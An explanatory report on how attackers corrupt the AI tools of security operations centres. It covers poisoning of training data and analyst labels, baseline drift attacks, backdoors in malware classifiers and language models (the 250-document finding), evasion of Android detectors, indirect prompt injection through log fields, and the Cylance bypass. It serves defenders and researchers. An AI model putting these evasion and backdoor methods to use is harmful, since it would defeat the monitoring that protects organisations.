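# Adversarial manipulation of AI in security operations: corrupted data, altered signals and misused automation

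## What do AI security tools do, and which of their inputs can an attacker influence?

Adversarial manipulation of AI in security operations means deliberately corrupting the data that automated security tools read or learn from, so that they reach conclusions that suit the attacker. The tools belong to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US not-for-profit research company, lists incident triage, analysis and response first among a SOC's functions. Triage means deciding which alerts need investigation.

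Machines have taken over part of that work mainly because there are so many alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and that in many organisations nearly half of the alerts are never investigated. Software that learns from data can sort alerts faster than people can, and language models can now read the logs behind an alert and write up what happened. But attackers create some of the entries in those logs, because anyone who tries a password, sends an email or runs a program leaves a record that becomes part of the defenders' evidence.

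### One alert, from the login page to the blocked address

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a company's remote-login page receives 300 wrong passwords in five minutes, for 40 staff accounts, all from one internet address. The login server records each attempt's time, the sender's address, the username as typed, a line of text the browser sends to identify itself, and the result. Security teams use the term "telemetry" for such logs and for the metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity.

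A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from firewalls, servers and laptops and converts them to a common format, since one device may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress". It raises alerts by comparing the logs with rules and with a baseline of ordinary activity. It can only work from the logs it receives. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and permissions. The SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two. In the login example, the SIEM receives the records and raises an alert.

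Bursts of failed logins are often harmless, caused by a phone retrying an old password or a misconfigured script. So a detector trained on earlier bursts with known outcomes scores the alert. It combines the number of failures, the number of accounts, the hour and the history of the address into a single score from 0 to 1, say 0.91. The SOC has set its threshold at 0.8, so the alert goes forward.

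An agent then investigates. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. Here the agent searches the SIEM to see whether any of the 300 attempts succeeded. It looks up the address in a threat intelligence feed, which contains shared information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. It reads the notes on similar past cases. It also queries the company's endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which runs on each computer, records its activity and can isolate it from the network. The agent finds no successful login and nothing odd on the staff laptops, so it concludes that an outsider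 was guessing passwords and recommends a block.

In the last step, a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) system carries out preset response steps called playbooks. The playbook for password guessing adds the address to the firewall's block list and opens a ticket. Other playbooks can quarantine a computer or revoke someone's credentials. Real SOCs arrange these components in different orders, and many have a person review the agent's verdict before a playbook runs, but most attacks on them exploit at least one of these steps.

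### Rules, detectors, assistants and agents

A fixed rule applies a condition that someone wrote, such as raising an alert when one address fails twenty logins in five minutes. An attacker who learns the threshold can stop at nineteen. A learned detector gets its boundary between normal and suspicious activity from training examples, so it can pick up combinations that nobody thought to write down. But because nobody wrote the boundary, people cannot easily tell where it lies or whether it has moved.

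SOCs use language models as assistants or as agents. An assistant explains an alert or drafts a query, and an analyst decides what to do. An agent runs the queries itself and may also start the response. The same model can fill both roles, because the difference lies in the tools and permissions the organisation gives it. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six national cyber security agencies from five countries argue that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Such tasks may include sorting duplicate alerts, but are unlikely to include cutting a production server off from the network.

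### How much SOCs use them, and how well they work

Some organisations seem to have gone further than the agencies would like. The SANS Institute, a security training and research company, surveyed 536 security and IT professionals about AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% now actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Incident investigation is the most common use, at 47%, followed by anomaly detection and automated incident response at 39% each. More than half of those who use AI are still experimenting or in early production, while 27% describe their deployment as mature production and 11% as mission-critical. Another 7% say that their AI operates with very little oversight. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* gives figures from a separate SANS survey of SOCs, which shows a similar gap between using AI and integrating it, with 79%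 using AI tools and 36% having built them into a defined workflow.

Reported failures have risen along with use. In the AI survey, 63% of practitioners say that AI has fallen well short in threat detection or response, compared with 45% the year before. They complain of false alarms, trouble recognising new threats and confident but wrong statements. About two-thirds say an AI tool misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% say it happened more than twenty times. When no human is involved, 49% say they trust AI to classify threats, 37% to triage alerts and 30% to confirm that a threat is real.

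These figures are weak evidence about security teams at large, because all 536 respondents confirmed that their organisation uses AI or plans to (though the report also gives 4% with no plans to adopt it). Bromiley works at a security vendor, and the SANS Institute (2026) names fourteen sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and Fortinet. More important here, the questions about shortcomings do not separate ordinary mistakes from those an attacker caused. On the most relevant question, about the AI-enabled attack techniques that organisations had observed or experienced, 42% ticked "adversarial attacks on AI models". That answer could cover anything from a prank on a public chatbot to a poisoned detector, and the report gives no cases.

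Only 25% of practitioners track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% track its false-positive rate. The most common measure, tracked by 45%, is time and money saved. A team that does not track recall is unlikely to notice a rise in false negatives, which are real attacks judged harmless. An attacker who manipulates a detector is usually trying to cause these errors.

The survey also covers attackers' own use of AI at length. This is a separate problem from manipulation of a SOC's AI tools, because an attacker can send a phishing email written by a language model without tampering with those tools.

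### What an attacker can reach

How much an attacker can influence depends on their access. An outsider can send web requests, emails and login attempts, and can publish material on the internet. An intruder already holds a stolen account or controls a computer (a "host") inside the organisation. The table shows how each can affect five inputs to the alert pipeline.

| Input | What an outsider can do | What an intruder can add |
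|---|---|---|
| Live telemetry | Choose the text, timing and origin of requests, logins and emails | Shape the process, file and command records of a controlled host; delete its local logs |
| Training data | Send traffic that a detector later learns from; submit samples to public collections | Alter stored examples or their labels, given access to the data store |
| Stored knowledge | Publish pages or reports that the SOC's tools retrieve | Edit internal documents, old tickets or an agent's saved notes |
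| Analysts' feedback | Provoke alerts that analysts will rightly close as harmless | Change verdicts through a stolen analyst account |
| Trigger for a response | Produce outside activity that meets a playbook's condition | Produce alarming activity on a chosen internal host or account |

Live telemetry is the easiest of these inputs for an attacker to influence. In the failed-login record, the sender chose the username and the browser line, and either field can hold a sentence instead of a name. The sender cannot simply forge the IP address, because a web login needs a two-way connection, but can choose which machines to send from. The sender also chooses when to make the attempt, and the server determines only the result.

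An attacker who controls a host has much more influence over its logs, because they can affect the source of the records as well as their content. Intruders delete and alter logs to hide their activity; the Australian Cyber Security Centre cites Volt Typhoon, a campaign that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state, as an example. Sending logs promptly to a central SIEM protects the records that have already left the machine, but it does not ensure that a compromised machine's later records are accurate.

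Training data and stored knowledge come partly from outside the organisation, even though it may guard them as internal assets. A detector that retrains every month on the company's own traffic learns partly from whoever sent that traffic. SOCs exchange attack indicators, as MITRE recommends, and SIEM products routinely take in threat intelligence. An outsider using these routes needs patience and has to get past whatever filtering the SOC applies. An attacker needs much more access if the organisation trains only on data it has collected and labelled under its own control.

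Analyst feedback is an easily overlooked input. When analysts close an alert as harmless, their verdict may become a training label or lead an engineer to raise a threshold. An attacker could exploit this without tampering with anything inside the SOC, for example by setting off the same meaningless alert every night for a month. The analysts would be right to close it each time, but the detector or the engineer would learn to ignore that pattern.

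An attacker can also trigger an automated response. Even without an attacker, badly configured SOAR platforms already mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate the systems concerned, which disrupts services. Someone who knows or guesses what triggers the response can set it off on purpose, for example by trying passwords from an IP address that the company's own travelling staff share.

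### Three aims, and where they sit in the NIST taxonomy

Attackers who manipulate these inputs mostly want one of three things. The first is to hide an attack, as when our password guesser spreads the attempts over a week and a hundred addresses so that no burst scores above 0.8. The second is to waste the defenders' effort by setting off a thousand decoy bursts, so that the real attack waits in a queue. The third is to cause a harmful response by making the organisation's own playbook lock out its staff or shut down a working system.

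The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy gives a common vocabulary for the techniques. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning attacked, the attacker's goal, the capabilities the attack requires and the attacker's knowledge of the system. Two attacker goals matter most here. An integrity violation makes a system work against its purpose and serve the attacker's, and hiding an attack is the clearest example. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable access to the system. A flood of decoys has a similar effect, but in a SOC the scarce resource is often the analysts' attention. A harmful response combines integrity and availability, because a wrong verdict inside the security tool makes something else unavailable.

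Evasion means changing an input to a deployed detector so that the detector classifies it as harmless. It requires what NIST calls "testing data control", a slightly misleading term for control over the inputs that a model receives after training. Indirect prompt injection also happens at deployment. The attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read as part of its task. This requires "resource control", the ability to modify the documents, web pages or other sources that the model takes in. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

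In a SOC, the same record can be an input to both a detector and an AI agent. For example, the detector converts a failed-login record into numbers, and the agent then reads the username in that record as text. An attacker can influence the numbers by timing the login attempt and the text by choosing the wording of the username.

NIST's taxonomy fits some other attacks less well. It lists poisoning a knowledge base, the documents that a language model consults, as a technique of indirect prompt injection. But a planted document can mislead an agent without instructing it, for instance by stating that a hostile address belongs to a trusted supplier. This is better classed separately, as false evidence, because a filter that searches for instructions would miss it. An attack on a playbook with a fixed trigger arguably falls outside the taxonomy, which covers only attacks that exploit the statistical,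 data-based nature of machine learning.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack they know everything about it, including its training data, while in a black-box attack they know little or nothing. Many black-box attacks rely on sending the model queries and reading its outputs. This is harder against a SOC's detector than against a public service, because the detector does not normally return its score to the person whose traffic it has scored. Attackers can instead build a substitute model and craft an attack against it that may also work on the real one, as often happens in research.

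Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, and requires control over some of the training data. The attacker changes that data so that the resulting model makes errors that help the attacker. A backdoor is a learned flaw that makes a model err only when a chosen pattern is present. It usually requires more control, because the attacker must put the pattern into both the training data and the later input that is supposed to get through. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to two security tools that learned from material attackers had sent them: a system that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and a spam filter, in 2008.

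## How can attackers corrupt the data a detector learns from?

Training data can be unrepresentative, outdated or partly mislabeled even when no one has tampered with it. Attackers benefit from these faults because each one leaves some kind of attack that the detector handles badly. In data poisoning, attackers create such faults deliberately.

### Blind spots that nobody planned

Datasets used to train Android malware detectors can be biased by accident. Researchers often take their samples from AndroZoo, a public archive of apps from Google Play, several Chinese stores and other sources. About 80% of the apps in the archive come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten antivirus scanners flag come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this ends up with harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese stores.

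Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, tested what a detector learns when its harmless and malicious examples come from different sources. They trained a simple classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. Then they repeated the experiment with the same harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. With one standard set of features, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

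An attacker who worked this out could put the address into a malicious app and push its score towards harmless. Arp and colleagues did not try this, and whether it would be enough depends on the app's other features. They describe a similar risk for network defence, where most of the attacks in a dataset might come from one region's IP addresses. A detector trained on that data could do well in tests and still miss an attacker who rents a server somewhere else, even if the attacker doesn't know why this works.

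These faults are common in published research. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% let the model learn from information it would not have in practice. More than half did not properly consider an attacker who targets the model itself. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still advises researchers to read the list of pitfalls before they design an experiment.

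Training data also becomes outdated as malware changes, so a detector trained on last year's samples gradually gets worse at detecting this year's. Many studies hide this decline by mixing old and new samples at random. The detector then trains on some malware that it would not yet have seen in real use, and recognises related samples in the test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, called this temporal bias. They also described spatial bias, which is testing on an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious samples.

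The ratio of harmless to malicious files greatly affects the share of a detector's alarms that are false. If a detector catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it raises 99 correct alarms and one false one on a test set with 100 of each. If harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 100 to 1, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

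An extended version of *TESSERACT*, by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), covers 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The researchers trained well-known detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following four years. Performance was up to 50% lower than under the biased conditions. These results may still overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged, about 9% of the archive. Arp and colleagues warn against removing uncertain cases from test data, since a deployed detector has to classify them too.

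Kan and colleagues conclude that detectors need regular retraining. This is sensible, but defenders must then keep taking in fresh samples, many of which attackers produce. Some systems use a second model, a drift detector, to spot samples unlike the training data and pass them on for retraining. An attacker then has to get past two models, although the second was also trained on data and may have its own weaknesses.

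### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Attackers who poison training data choose samples knowing that a defender will train a model on them. They want the model to make a particular error, even though the defender is honestly trying to keep ordinary errors to a minimum.

Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let *D* be the clean training data, *P* the samples that the attacker plants, and *θ* the settings that the model learns. *L* measures the model's ordinary error on its training data, and *A* measures how much of the attacker's chosen error the finished model makes. The attacker's problem is then:

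choose *P* to maximise *A*(*θ\**), where *θ\** is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *D* and *P* together)

The attacker also faces a limit on *P*, such as a maximum number of samples or a requirement that every planted file still run. The defender solves only the inner problem, usually without knowing the outer one exists.

This is hard to solve exactly because the model must be retrained for every candidate for *P*, so attackers approximate. They may train a substitute model, or start with an ordinary sample and adjust it step by step in the direction that raises *A*. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the step-by-step method in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on a widely used type of classifier. They note that attackers can get samples into the training data through public repositories and decoy computers that collect malware.

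There are three types of poisoning, which differ in the choice of *A*. In general degradation, *A* is the error rate over all inputs. An attacker might feed our login detector so much confusing traffic that its scores become useless. The SOC would probably notice, since false alarms would rise or known attacks would start to go undetected.

A targeted attack makes the detector fail on a chosen case, such as password guessing from one particular address. The detector keeps working for everything else, so its overall performance scores barely change.

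For a backdoor, *A* counts errors on inputs that carry the attacker's pattern. *F* is the cleanly trained detector and *F*ᵇ is the poisoned one. The attacker wants *F*ᵇ to classify every ordinary file as *F* does. When a malicious file carries the pattern, however, *F*ᵇ should output "harmless" where *F* would output "malicious". Testing on clean data cannot reveal such a backdoor because both detectors give the same outputs.

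An attacker who cannot alter the labels has to plant samples whose labels are correct. Researchers call this a clean-label attack.

### Correct labels and a useless signature

Correct labels did not protect Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for internet worms. It targeted polymorphic worms, whose bytes change from copy to copy except for a few strings that the attack needs to work. Polygraph's simplest method was to collect samples of a worm, find the strings that appeared in every sample, and block any traffic that contained all of those strings.

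*Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song, showed how an attacker could exploit this rule. The attacker adds several hundred meaningless strings to every early copy of the worm. Polygraph finds them in all its samples and includes them in the signature. The attacker then leaves one string out of new copies, which no longer match the signature. When Polygraph obtains a new copy and corrects the signature, the attacker drops another string. With 400 such strings, the signature catches nothing until Polygraph has seen 400 samples.

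That version requires the worm's author to know when the signature has changed. In a simpler one, each copy includes each of α meaningless strings with probability *p*. Some strings will appear in all of the first *s* samples by chance, and the signature will demand them. Newsome and colleagues derived the expected share of later copies that the signature misses:

missed share = 1 − *p* to the power (α × *pˢ*)

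With 400 strings and a probability of 0.995, the formula gives about 52% after 200 samples. When the researchers ran the attack against Polygraph's learner, the results matched the formula.

They then simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with the defenders watching 1,000 addresses. Without the trick, Polygraph needed five samples to stop a polymorphic worm, which by then had infected 4,990 computers, or about 0.5%. Dropping strings one at a time raised this to 330,000, or 33%. The simulation favoured the defenders, because every new signature reached every computer instantly and every sample that Polygraph treated as a worm really was one.

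Polygraph's second method scored strings by how much more often they appeared in worm traffic than in harmless traffic. The meaningless strings did not fool it, because it set its threshold using the harmless samples. But Newsome and colleagues found another attack, in which the worm's author picks strings typical of some uncommon but legitimate kind of request and puts a few of them in each copy of the worm. Legitimate requests that contain the full set then look more suspicious than the worm, so any threshold that catches the worm also blocks those requests.

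Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, extended the analysis to signature learners in general and proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes an attacker can force, so the weakness is not solely due to Polygraph's design.

### Raising the normal level a little each day

Many detectors learn what normal activity looks like instead of using a list of known attacks. They raise an alarm when activity departs from this baseline, which they keep updating as the organisation changes. An attacker can exploit these updates by keeping their activity just below the level that triggers an alarm.

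Suppose a server normally receives 100 connections an hour and the alarm sounds at 30 above normal. Each day the detector sets the new normal to 0.9 of the old one plus 0.1 of that day's level. An attacker wants to make 100 extra connections an hour, but doing so immediately would set off the alarm, so the attacker adds only 29 on the first day. This raises normal to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 129, or 102.9. If the attacker keeps the total 29 above normal every day, normal rises by 0.1 × 29, or 2.9, each day.

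| Start of day | Learned normal | Alarm sounds at | Total with attacker's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 130.0 | 129.0 |
| 10 | 126.1 | 156.1 | 155.1 |
| 20 | 155.1 | 185.1 | 184.1 |
| 26 | 172.5 | 202.5 | 200.0 |

After 25 days, the detector does not flag 200 connections an hour, even though the server's ordinary traffic has not changed and the detector has applied its rule correctly every day.

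Slower learning helps a little. If each new day had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the attacker would need 49 days. But the detector would also take longer to accept a real change, such as the opening of a new office, and would raise false alarms in the meantime. The attacker also has to keep up the extra traffic. If it stopped after day 25, the detector's baseline would fall back to about 135 within a week.

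The example favors the attacker, who knows the current normal exactly and never overshoots. On a real server, ordinary traffic fluctuates, and one busy afternoon on top of the attacker's 29 would trigger the alarm. How far an attacker can push a detector like this depends on what they know and how much of the data they control. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, by Kloft and Laskov, derives the best attack on a detector that measures distance from a moving average, and the limits on what that attack can achieve under different conditions.

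### ANTIDOTE and the boiling frog

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied gradual poisoning on a larger system. The detector watched traffic on all links of a backbone network and used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, a US research network, four directions captured most of the ordinary variation. The detector treated those as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic fell outside them.

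The attacker wants to knock a victim offline by flooding one route with traffic. During the week before, the attacker adds irregular amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, to that route. This makes traffic on the route vary widely, so when the detector retrains at the end of the week, its model of normal variation shifts towards the variation on that route. Most of the later flood then fits this model of normal traffic.

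The researchers wrote the attacker's task as a two-level problem of the kind described above. The attacker chooses chaff to maximize the size of the flood that a detector, trained on the ordinary traffic plus the chaff, still classifies as harmless. A cap on the total chaff keeps the answer realistic. The researchers could not solve this problem exactly, but their approximate solution was for the attacker to put chaff only on the route they intend to attack.

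*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier abstract by the same group, reports that the detector missed 4% of simulated floods when trained on clean data. An attacker who could see the traffic entering the network at one point, and added chaff when it was already heavy, doubled this miss rate by raising traffic along the route by an average of 4%. A 10% increase raised the miss rate to 24%. With the same increase, an all-knowing attacker, a limiting case the researchers consider unrealistic, raised it to 38%.

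The group also tested a slower attack, which they named Boiling Frog, in which the attacker adds a little more chaff each week. Before retraining, the detector discards whatever it flags as abnormal, but anything it misses stays in the data and helps define normal for the following week. Increasing the chaff by 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of getting the flood through.

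This last figure comes from artificial data. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector did not work consistently from week to week even without an attacker. The researchers argue that steady artificial traffic should have been an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is stronger evidence of weakness. That seems fair, but nobody showed a boiling-frog attack succeeding on the real network. The 4% and 24% figures do come from real traffic, with simulated floods, in two weeks that the researchers chose because the detector performed best on them. The second half of the 2009 paper presents a defence based on medians, which a few extreme values cannot easily shift.

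### A backdoor in a malware classifier

Companies that sell malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for training, far more than they can collect and check themselves. They buy many of them from threat intelligence platforms, where anyone can submit a file and a pool of antivirus engines labels it. Attackers can submit files too, but they cannot control how the engines label them, so they need a clean-label attack, which corrupts the training data without changing any labels.

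*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the attacker adds the same mark to many harmless programs and submits them. The mark is a combination of ordinary properties, such as particular values in a program's header. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate the mark with harmless software. The attacker later puts the mark on malware so that the classifier will take it for harmless software.

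The difficult part is choosing properties that will sway the classifier. The researchers used SHAP, a tool that estimates how far each property of a file pushed the result towards malicious or harmless. Defenders normally use it to understand a model's classifications. The researchers picked influential properties, then chose values for them that were rare or gave the classifier little evidence either way. They also devised a stealthier method that copies combinations of values already common among harmless programs.

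The researchers tested the attack on EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs described by 2,351 numerical properties. The training set held 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious. The researchers added 6,000 programs, equal to 1% of the set, each carrying a mark made of eight properties. A common type of classifier, built from decision trees, then caught fewer than 3% of the marked malicious programs that a version trained on clean data had caught. Its accuracy on unmarked programs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network needed a larger mark to be fooled, and it still caught about 5% of the marked malicious programs when the mark used 32 properties.

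These figures assume that the attacker can set any property to any value found in real harmless files. In practice, many changes would break the program. The researchers built a tool that could reliably alter only 17 of the 2,351 properties. With that restriction, the tree-based classifier still caught a little over half of the marked malware. The stealthier method was less effective, with 83% caught, but its planted files were much harder to detect. A screening technique that found all 6,000 planted files from the cruder methods found only about 200 from the stealthier one.

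The researchers also checked whether marked files still worked. All the harmless programs that their tool managed to mark kept their harmless label, while 61% to 66% of the marked malware remained malicious. Similar attacks succeeded against classifiers for PDF documents and Android apps.

Having to poison 1% of the training data may be the main obstacle to attacking a commercial product. With a training set of ten million files, the attacker would have to get 100,000 files through the vendor's selection. The attacker also needs to know which properties the classifier uses. Severi and colleagues showed that smaller amounts had some effect and that an attacker could prepare the mark on a substitute model, but they did not poison a working product. Later research tried to make backdoors harder to find. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) presents a selective attack, meant to protect particular malware without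 changing the classifier's verdicts on other malicious files.

### Labels from antivirus engines and from analysts

Shared malware labels are uncertain because antivirus engines disagree and change their verdicts as new information about a file becomes available. Researchers have to decide how many engines must flag a file before it counts as malicious. Kan and colleagues required four, Arp and colleagues used ten in their experiment with app stores, and the EMBER collection used 40. A file that six engines flag would count as malicious under the first threshold but not under the other two.

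An attacker may be able to exploit the cut-off without controlling any engine. If few engines detect a new piece of malware at first, a company that labels it too early may mark it as harmless, and the next version of its detector will learn from that wrong label. Arp and colleagues advise waiting until the verdicts settle, although this means the detector goes without the newest samples for longer.

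In a SOC, many labels come from the organisation's own analysts, and an attacker can skew them by repeatedly triggering harmless alerts. Suppose a pattern of remote logins has caused ten alerts, four of which were real attacks. The detector learns that 40% of such alerts are real. An attacker then triggers the same pattern 30 times without doing anything harmful, and the analysts correctly close every alert. This lowers the rate to four out of 40, or 10%. If the SOC hides patterns that are real less than 15% of the time, no one will see the next alert of this kind.

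The attacker changed only how often a harmless version of the pattern occurred, much as the worm's author in *Paragraph* changed the worm's appearance but not the labels. A SOC could partly protect itself by counting 30 similar alerts from one source as a single case, although a patient attacker could use several sources.

A wrong verdict does more lasting damage because it becomes training data. If an analyst closes a real attack as harmless, the organisation misses that attack and the detector learns to treat similar ones as harmless.

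The evidence for poisoning through analysts is mostly indirect. The closest parallel is spam filters, whose users label the training data by marking messages as junk. Newsome and colleagues explain how their attack on Polygraph's scoring method would apply to such filters. But spam filters often learn from each user's clicks automatically, while a SOC's exposure depends on whether it trains on its analysts' verdicts and, if so, whether it reviews them first.

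### How few documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models learn from far more data than any malware classifier, and much of it is text from public websites. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model of every size they tried (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

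They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The amount of training text was proportional to the model's size. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

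The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. By the end of training, the increases exceeded 200 in models of every size. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

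The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This matters for SOCs that use language models, but it does not show that an attacker could make a security agent miss attacks by planting 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an analyst would notice it. A useful backdoor would have to make an agent judge a certain kind of attack harmless while handling the rest of the investigation sensibly. Souly and colleagues did not test anything so complex, and they say harder behaviours may need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives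 the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The largest model they trained from scratch was also small by current standards.

The result also may not apply to malware classifiers and login detectors, which learn from tables of measurements and use different methods. If a fixed number of files were enough there too, the 100,000 files in the earlier calculation would be less of an obstacle. Severi and colleagues varied the share of poisoned files but kept the EMBER training set the same size, so their experiments don't show whether a fixed number is enough.

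The fine-tuning result is closer to what a SOC might do, such as adapting a language model to its own past cases. But in those experiments the attacker wrote both the request and the model's answer. In a SOC, an outsider can write part of the request, such as the username in a failed login, but the analyst writes the verdict that serves as the answer. To control that verdict, the attacker would need a stolen account or a case that an honest analyst would close as harmless.

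## How can attackers alter the signals a trained detector receives?

Attackers who cannot alter a detector's training data can still alter the inputs it receives in use. They can modify a malicious file or network traffic to evade detection, which succeeds only if the detector scores the modified version as harmless and it still works as the attacker intended. Attackers who control a computer can also falsify or block the records it sends, so that the detector scores events that never happened or receives nothing.

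### Why a program is harder to disguise than a picture

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Programs are harder to alter, since one wrong byte may stop them running. The attacker also has less direct control over the detector's input, because a malware detector works from features, measured properties such as the permissions an app requests or the web addresses in its code. An attacker may know which features would lead the detector to score a program as harmless, yet not have a working program with those features.

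Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set this problem out formally. A detector converts a file *z* into a list of numbers, φ(*z*), and computes a score *h* from that list. If a positive score means malicious, the attacker has to turn *z* into another file, *z′*, for which:

*h*(φ(*z′*)) < 0

An attacker can calculate how each pixel in an image affects the detector's score and adjust the pixels accordingly. For software, the attacker usually can't work backwards from a list of features to a program, because many programs share the same list and some lists match no program.

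The new file also has to meet four constraints:

- The attacker's tools must be able to make the change automatically. Adding code is usually easier than removing it.
- The program must still do what it did before. Researchers check this with tests, because no general procedure can prove that two programs behave identically.
- The change must survive any clean-up before scoring, such as the removal of code that the program never uses.
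- The file must look ordinary to a person who inspects it.

These constraints make evasion harder. Suppose a detector gives a malicious app 4 points and subtracts 2.5 for each calendar screen of a type common in harmless apps. Adding two such screens would bring the score to −1. But the attacker has to copy each screen from a real app, along with the code it depends on, and that code has other features that add 0.5 points per screen. Two screens then bring the score only to 0, so the attacker needs a third to get below 0. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unwanted additions side-effect features.

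They then built such an attack for Android, which copied pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones and ensured the added code would never run. The data came from about 170,000 apps dated 2017 and 2018. They attacked DREBIN, a well-known research detector, and a hardened version of it that forces an attacker to change more features. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and the hardened version caught 4,108. The attack got every detected app past both detectors, excluding those on which the researchers' code-editing tool crashed. Editing an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

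The hardened detector missed about 1,200 more unmodified malicious apps than DREBIN did, and still failed against this attack. It made the attacker add more features, but this was easy because each piece of copied code contained many.

The 100% figure depends on the attacker knowing everything about the detector. Both detectors examine an app's code without running it, so code that never runs can fool them. It would do little to fool software that watches what the app does on a phone. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, but relied on the design of the attack to keep the malicious behaviour intact.

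Network traffic has different constraints. The password guesser from the earlier example cannot disguise a guess, because each one has to reach the server as a login attempt, so the guesser can only spread them out. If 300 guesses are spread evenly over a week and a hundred addresses, each address makes three and the server receives one about every 34 minutes, which may well stay below the threshold. But the attack now takes 2,000 times as long and needs a hundred machines.

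### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Researchers have also evaded CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product owned by BlackBerry that used a neural network to classify files. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which showed that the model had a strong bias towards a particular video game. The model could score a malicious file as harmless if the file also contained certain traces of the game. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, those traces overrode evidence of malicious code that the engine would otherwise have acted on.

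The bias apparently came from an attempt to recognise legitimate software. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which reports software vulnerabilities, attributes it to unusual design choices that let the model approve known software. A conventional list of approved software identifies an exact file, so any alteration breaks the match, but Cylance's model relied on details that a different file could also contain. This resembles the Android classifier that learned to associate the address of Google's app store with harmless apps, except that this shortcut was found in a commercial product.

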